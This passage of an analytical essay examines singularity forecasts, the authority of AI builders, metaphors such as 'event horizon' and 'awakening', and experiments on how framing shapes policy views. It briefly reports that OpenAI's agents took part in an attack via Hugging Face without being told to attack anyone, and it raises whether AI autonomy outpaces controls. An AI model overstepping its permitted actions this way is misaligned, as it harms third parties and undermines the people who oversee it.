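| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | 35 | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | 12 to 37 | Four years left |
| Kurzweil, 2001: $1,000 buys the computing power of a brain by about 2023 | 22 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999: machines match human intelligence by 2029 | 30 | Three years left |
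| Kurzweil, 2005: the Singularity in 2045 | 40 | Nineteen years left |

Krüger reports that Moravec and Minsky grew more cautious as they aged, and that their latest estimates put superhuman AI no earlier than 2050. Kurzweil, by contrast, has kept his date of 2029 since 1999 and his date of 2045 since 2005. Krüger even criticises him for bringing salvation forward by half a century, because his 1999 book had humans and machines merging by 2099. That comparison is a little unfair, since a process that begins in 2045 could be complete by 2099.

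Kurzweil has kept to his predicted date, but that doesn't make it right, and he has missed at least one earlier milestone. He predicted that by 2023, $1,000 would buy computing power equal to a human brain's. Nvidia's leading consumer graphics card that year cost about $1,600 and could do around $6.6 \times 10^{14}$ low-precision calculations per second, which per $1,000 is about a fiftieth of what he predicted. The miss matters less than it might seem, because nobody knows how much computing a brain does, and companies have made great progress in AI by running very large numbers of expensive chips.

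Vinge's forecast is the best test because it gives both an earliest and a latest date. Part of it may already have failed. Vinge also wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Hughes takes this to mean that such an intelligence would exist by 2023, and none did. A defender could reply that Vinge was right about the means, even though nobody had yet built the intelligence, and that his latest date has not yet passed.

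The passing years should lower confidence even before the window closes. Suppose that in 1993 someone put a 90% chance on superhuman intelligence arriving in Vinge's window, spread evenly over its 26 years, and 10% on a later date or never. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years have passed without it. If nothing else had changed, the chance that it will arrive in the remaining four should have fallen to 58%. The rapid progress of AI since 2022 is a reason to raise the estimate again, and a forecast, unlike a prophecy, changes with both kinds of evidence.

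If 2030 ends without greater-than-human intelligence, a forecaster should become less confident and ask which assumption was wrong. Moving the date to 2050 with the same confidence would repeat what Miller's followers did.

Believers could also copy the Adventists by lowering the standard and declaring that the singularity has already happened. Altman came close when he wrote that the takeoff had started. Even if he was right, that would not fulfil Vinge's forecast, which requires machines or enhanced people that surpass humans in general, not only in mathematics. A fair test in 2030 has to use Vinge's 1993 definition.

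Kurzweil also made forecasts about daily life in 2029, which are easier to judge. According to Krüger, he wrote that hardly anyone would work in factories, farming or transport by that year. About a quarter of the world's workers still farm, so this prediction will almost certainly fail, even if machines match human intelligence by then.

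## What singularity talk does to authority and expectations

A forecast can change what people do long before anyone can check it. When the head of an AI company announces that the singularity has begun, whether or not it has, a minister may ask the company for advice, a rival may raise its spending, and a student may give up on a career that takes ten years to train for.

### What the builders know

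Technocratic claims about the singularity come from the people who build AI systems, who say what is coming and how fast, and often who should manage it. Their knowledge supports some of these claims better than others. An engineer who has used an unreleased model knows more than outsiders about what it can do. But she probably knows less than a hospital manager about how soon hospitals will adopt it, and her job gives her no special standing to decide who should control it.

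Politicians sometimes accept both the warnings about AI and the authority of those who make them. Fisher and Severini describe what followed a public statement in May 2023, in which AI scientists and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed steps towards global governance of AI and said the loudest alarms came from the developers themselves. He presented the warning as the view of "scientists and experts", although experts disagreed about whether AGI would be dangerous or even transform society.

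There are decent reasons to defer to the builders. Rules for AI will hardly work without the companies' cooperation, and most people know little about how the technology works. But Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who predicts that AI will transform society has to take a position on three questions that technical knowledge cannot settle:

- whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, and how people would recognise one;
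- how much of the past to use when predicting technology;
- whether innovations will outpace the obstacles to further innovation.

They go too far on the last of these. Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure exactly that, with a rough estimate that the feedback loop in AI research is at about 0.6, where 1 would sustain it. On the other two points, some leading experts would agree. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament, and attributed his own worry to being "mildly depressed".

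Surveys of experts can make such judgements look more solid than they are. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on polls, which suggested that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Only 31% of the people invited to the more recent poll replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who thought AGI was a silly topic were unlikely to attend such a conference or answer the survey.

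Sceptics also rely on assumptions about history. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. Internet use is now about 92% in the United States and still rising. He had said the figure was only notional, but his belief that growth follows S-curves did not enable him to predict where this one would flatten.

Fisher and Severini want philosophers, historians and political theorists to take a larger part in the debate, and they blame universities for leaving long-run questions to the technology industry. Historians may be no better than engineers at predicting AI, but they could check whether the historical patterns engineers cite are real.

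### How a forecast becomes a fate

Many singularity forecasters describe what is coming as inevitable. Kurzweil has called the Singularity our "destiny", and in 2021 Altman described the coming future as "unstoppable". In 1983 Vinge was more certain that the singularity would come than about how it would, and he thought the details were unimportant. His position is hard to argue with because people who want to prevent the singularity need to know what would cause it.

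Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to lead Microsoft's AI division, gives more ordinary reasons in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, including demand, falling costs and the incentives of chief executives. Yet he treats exponential growth as beyond doubt, and Fisher and Severini complain that he turns "technology" into a giant living out its own fate. Each of his causes depends on decisions that people could make differently. Customers can refuse a product, governments can tax it, and shareholders can change what they pay executives for. A forecast that leaves these people out makes their choices seem inevitable.

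Such a forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Suppose ten companies would all rather not build a superintelligence, but each will build one if it expects at least five of the others to. If they all expect nobody to build one, nobody will, but if they all expect everybody to, everybody will. Either expectation would prove correct, so a confident prediction that superintelligence is inevitable could lead them all to build one when otherwise none would have. Fisher and Severini similarly write that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

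Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling. From the 1990s, chipmakers published joint roadmaps of the improvements they expected, and equipment suppliers planned their research to meet them. Many people in the 1960s also expected supersonic passenger travel to become normal, but their belief was not enough. Concorde entered service in 1976 and retired in 2003 without a successor, because it was noisy and used too much fuel. If ideas in AI research get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows, an intelligence explosion might not happen even if every company believes it will.

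### Brand on haste

Stewart Brand created the *Whole Earth Catalog* and helped found the Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking. In his essay *The Singularity*, Brand (1999) argued that "the mere prospect of a technological Singularity changes behavior". He wrote that people had begun to measure the near future in months instead of years and the distant future in years instead of decades, and that they treated anything further off as unknowable. In these conditions, he wrote, haste "switches from a vice to a virtue", and people praise as decisive what they would once have called reckless.

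Expecting a singularity would shorten people's plans. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance each year of a break that makes today's plans useless. A benefit ten years away is then worth about 60% of its usual value to you, and one thirty years away about 21%. If the chance is 20% a year, those figures fall to 11% and 0.1%, which leaves little reason to make slow investments such as planting an orchard.

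Haste doesn't follow from the same reasoning. If an irreversible change is coming, one might want more time beforehand to check for mistakes. Rushing makes sense only for someone who gains by arriving first, or who thinks a worse person will otherwise get there. So Brand's claim about haste depends on rivalry as well as on the horizon.

Brand gave no data, and he was inclined to notice a lack of long-term thinking because he campaigned for it. Companies' behaviour since then doesn't fit his account neatly. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island, which a company would be unlikely to do if it considered the 2030s unknowable.

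Brand's remarks about authority have aged better. He thought that accelerating technology might pull society apart, as tidal forces would an astronaut near a black hole. Some people would keep up with each new technology while others fell behind, until the world made sense only to "those near the leading edges of technology". Everyone else would then have to take their word for what was going on. Still, Brand assumed that people would somehow dodge the singularity, and he recommended warning about it early and starting to "build in correctives".

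### A point of no return, or an awakening

Talk of a point of no return can support opposite advice, depending on when the speaker says it occurs. If it is still to come, there is a case for stopping, or at least slowing down, while people still can. But if it has already passed, as Altman said of the event horizon, voting on whether to continue is useless and the public can only adapt. Changing the date from next year to last year therefore removes a political choice, even if the rest of the description stays the same.

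The technology executive Robert Szczerba, quoted by The Week, finds no evidence that people have passed such a point. He wants businesses to ask what their AI systems can do today without supervision, and what evidence would show that the systems' autonomy is growing faster than the controls on it. Managers can start on both questions now without deciding whether the singularity has begun.

Talk of an awakening instead presents AI as a creature to be understood. In a speech in October 2025, Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark said that people who turn on the light now find real creatures. The blogger Alberto Romero quotes the speech at length in *On the Psychology of AI People* (2025), including Clark's warning that AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".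 If a creature has woken up, it seems sensible to watch it, find out what it wants and perhaps ask what people owe it. The staff of AI companies become its interpreters because they have spent the most time with it.

This way of talking can also shift blame. Riemer and Peter, quoted in The Week, say that "anthropomorphic seduction" makes the Hugging Face attack sound like an awakening, when in their view it showed "a gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, likewise warns that organisations may overstate how independent their systems are and so hide the human decisions behind those systems.

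Calling AI a mere tool has the opposite fault. A hammer doesn't leave the workshop and break into the house next door, but OpenAI's agents did something similar without being told to attack anyone. Clark's word "creature" at least allows for this, and it need not excuse the company, since the law has long held people responsible for damage done by their animals.

### What the speakers stand to gain

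The 2026 announcements came amid record valuations for AI companies and preparations for a stock-market listing. Investors who think a company has started the singularity will presumably pay more for its shares. There may be pettier motives too. Marcus told his readers that Altman was "simply aping Elon", according to The Week, and Altman did make his announcement soon after a similar post by Musk.

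Romero says the people making such statements may be dishonest, right, or sincere but wrong. He accepts that marketing plays some part but thinks it "deeply unserious" to treat it as the main explanation. Altman's record partly supports Romero. In early 2015, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He co-founded OpenAI months later, so he did not write this to raise the company's share price.

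Sincere agreement inside AI companies that AGI will arrive soon is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who expect AGI are more likely to work on it. Suppose 10% of computer scientists expect it soon, and they are ten times as likely as the others to join an AI company. Then about 53% of the companies' recruits will be believers before any of them has seen an unreleased model.

Some of the same speakers have asked for binding rules or a slower pace, which seems unlikely to help them sell shares. Fisher and Severini quote an explanation from the investor Marc Andreessen, who charges that some chief executives warn of danger because they would make more money behind regulatory barriers, as part of a government-blessed "cartel" protected from start-ups. This is a fair suspicion about rules that only large companies can afford to follow, but it is less convincing when the request is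 to slow the largest companies down. Andreessen also has interests of his own, since he invests in AI.

| Fact about the speaker | What it suggests about sincerity | What it suggests about truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gains money if people believe the claim | A reason to make the claim without believing it | Nothing |
| Asks for binding rules | Probably some real worry, unless the rules mainly hurt rivals | Nothing directly |
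| Said the same before there was money in it | Fairly good evidence of sincerity | Very little |
| Has seen unreleased models | Nothing | Some weight for claims about those models, much less for claims about society |

Only the last fact in the table helps much in judging whether a claim is true, and outsiders cannot use it properly until the companies let them test the models.

It is also unclear whether alarming talk brings in money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that warnings of catastrophe increased hype and investment, and offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and faster development then made more people worry about catastrophe. Worry and investment would rise together under either explanation, so the fact that they did doesn't show which is right.

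### Crime as a beast or a virus

Psychologists can test whether the choice of metaphor changes what people want done. The best-known experiments concern crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a beast and half that it was a virus, with the same statistics in both versions. The researchers then asked what Addison should do and sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and prisons, and social reform, such as better schools.

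In the first experiment, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, compared with 56% of the virus group. Only 3% named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most named the statistics. The table includes the later experiments in the same paper and one from 2015.

| Experiment | Answers counted | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011: metaphor repeated through the report | 455 | 74% | 56% |
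| 2011: one word in the opening sentence | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011: word shown before a report with no metaphor | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| 2011: one word at the start, people choose what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011: the same, with the word at the end | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| 2015: one word at the start, people choose between patrols and schools | 521 | 61% | 53% |

The metaphor thus seemed to work only when it described crime and people read it first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* that it also worked when people chose from a list of policies.

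Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tried to reproduce the result and found no effect of the metaphor in any of four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They also added a group who read simply that crime was a problem. People ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two were enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the average was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

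They did find that people favoured enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever word they saw. The change in questions may partly explain this, because people ranked policies for the ten largest cities before reading and for one troubled city afterwards.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one of the five policies differently. In 2011 people rated neighbourhood watch schemes as slightly closer to enforcement, at 59 on a scale from 0 to 100, but by 2014 the rating had fallen to 37. When they counted the schemes as reform and combined Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own, 34% of the beast group and 30% of the virus group chose enforcement. But under the old classification the combined data showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, so the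 result isn't very secure.

Their 2015 experiment with only two policies avoids that problem, and the two metaphor groups differed by about eight percentage points. They called the result significant because more than half of the choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups' percentages gives a weaker result, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. The 2011 paper also claimed that the metaphors made more difference than party loyalty. In the two-policy experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, so the gap between the parties was almost three times the gap between the metaphors.

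*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) tested 115 people, nearly all students. It found an effect in the expected direction, but only with a lenient one-sided test and after excluding the 26% who proposed equal amounts of enforcement and reform. The effect was no longer significant when the analysis included those people, as the original study had.

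Metaphors probably have a small effect on what people think about crime, which fits the wider research on persuasion. This does not show that one mention of an event horizon would make the public give up on regulating AI. The effect could be larger for AI, because most people already have opinions about crime and few have thought much about superintelligence. The public also hears about the singularity repeatedly, from famous people, whereas the volunteers in the crime studies read one anonymous paragraph.

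### Catastrophe headlines and present harms

Critics of doom talk often say it distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated various possible results of AI.

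The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. This difference disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely.

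This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which reading about doom makes people care less about everything else. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them, even though a person can rate every danger highly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar reservation, listing funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions the experiments leave open.

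The public also has its own images of AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for metaphors describing AI and collected more than 12,000 answers over a year. Some people saw AI as a useful tool, others as an assistant or a companion to confide in, and others as a threat to their livelihoods. The metaphors helped predict how much people trusted AI and wanted to use it, but this doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust, because someone who already distrusts AI will naturally call it a thief. Company leaders who talk about horizons and awakenings are therefore addressing people who mostly picture something more ordinary, and it isn't obvious that the grander image will replace it.

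### How to test the two images

None of these experiments compares the image of a black hole with that of enlightenment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers a partial model for such a comparison. It surveyed AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts to read, including Joy's warning and a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. But whole essays differ in their arguments, authors and vividness, so this design could not show that an image caused a difference in readers' reactions.

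A better test would give everyone the same short report on AI progress and change only the opening sentence. Four groups would read either that humanity is crossing an event horizon or that a new intelligence is awakening, with a hopeful or frightening outcome for each. Varying the outcome would help separate the effect of the image from the effect of its mood, since an event horizon already sounds bad and an awakening sounds good. A fifth group would read that AI is improving quickly.

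The researchers would then ask whether the public can still influence what happens, and whether companies, governments or voters should decide. They could also ask each person to divide a fixed budget between preventing the change, preparing for it and speeding it up, which would require trade-offs that ratings do not. They could test Brand's claim by asking whether a 20-year-old should start ten years of medical training.

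The dispute over neighbourhood watch schemes suggests that, before the experiment, a separate group should judge which answers fit which image and the researchers should publish that classification. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one in the two-policy crime experiment, the researchers would need about 660 people in each experimental group, or 3,300 altogether.

If readers felt more powerless when a report described the singularity as a horizon than when it described it as an awakening, even though both reports ended happily, the image itself would be the cause. Critics of singularity talk could set aside the black-hole imagery and focus on what speakers promise and threaten if only the hopeful or frightening ending changed how powerless readers felt.
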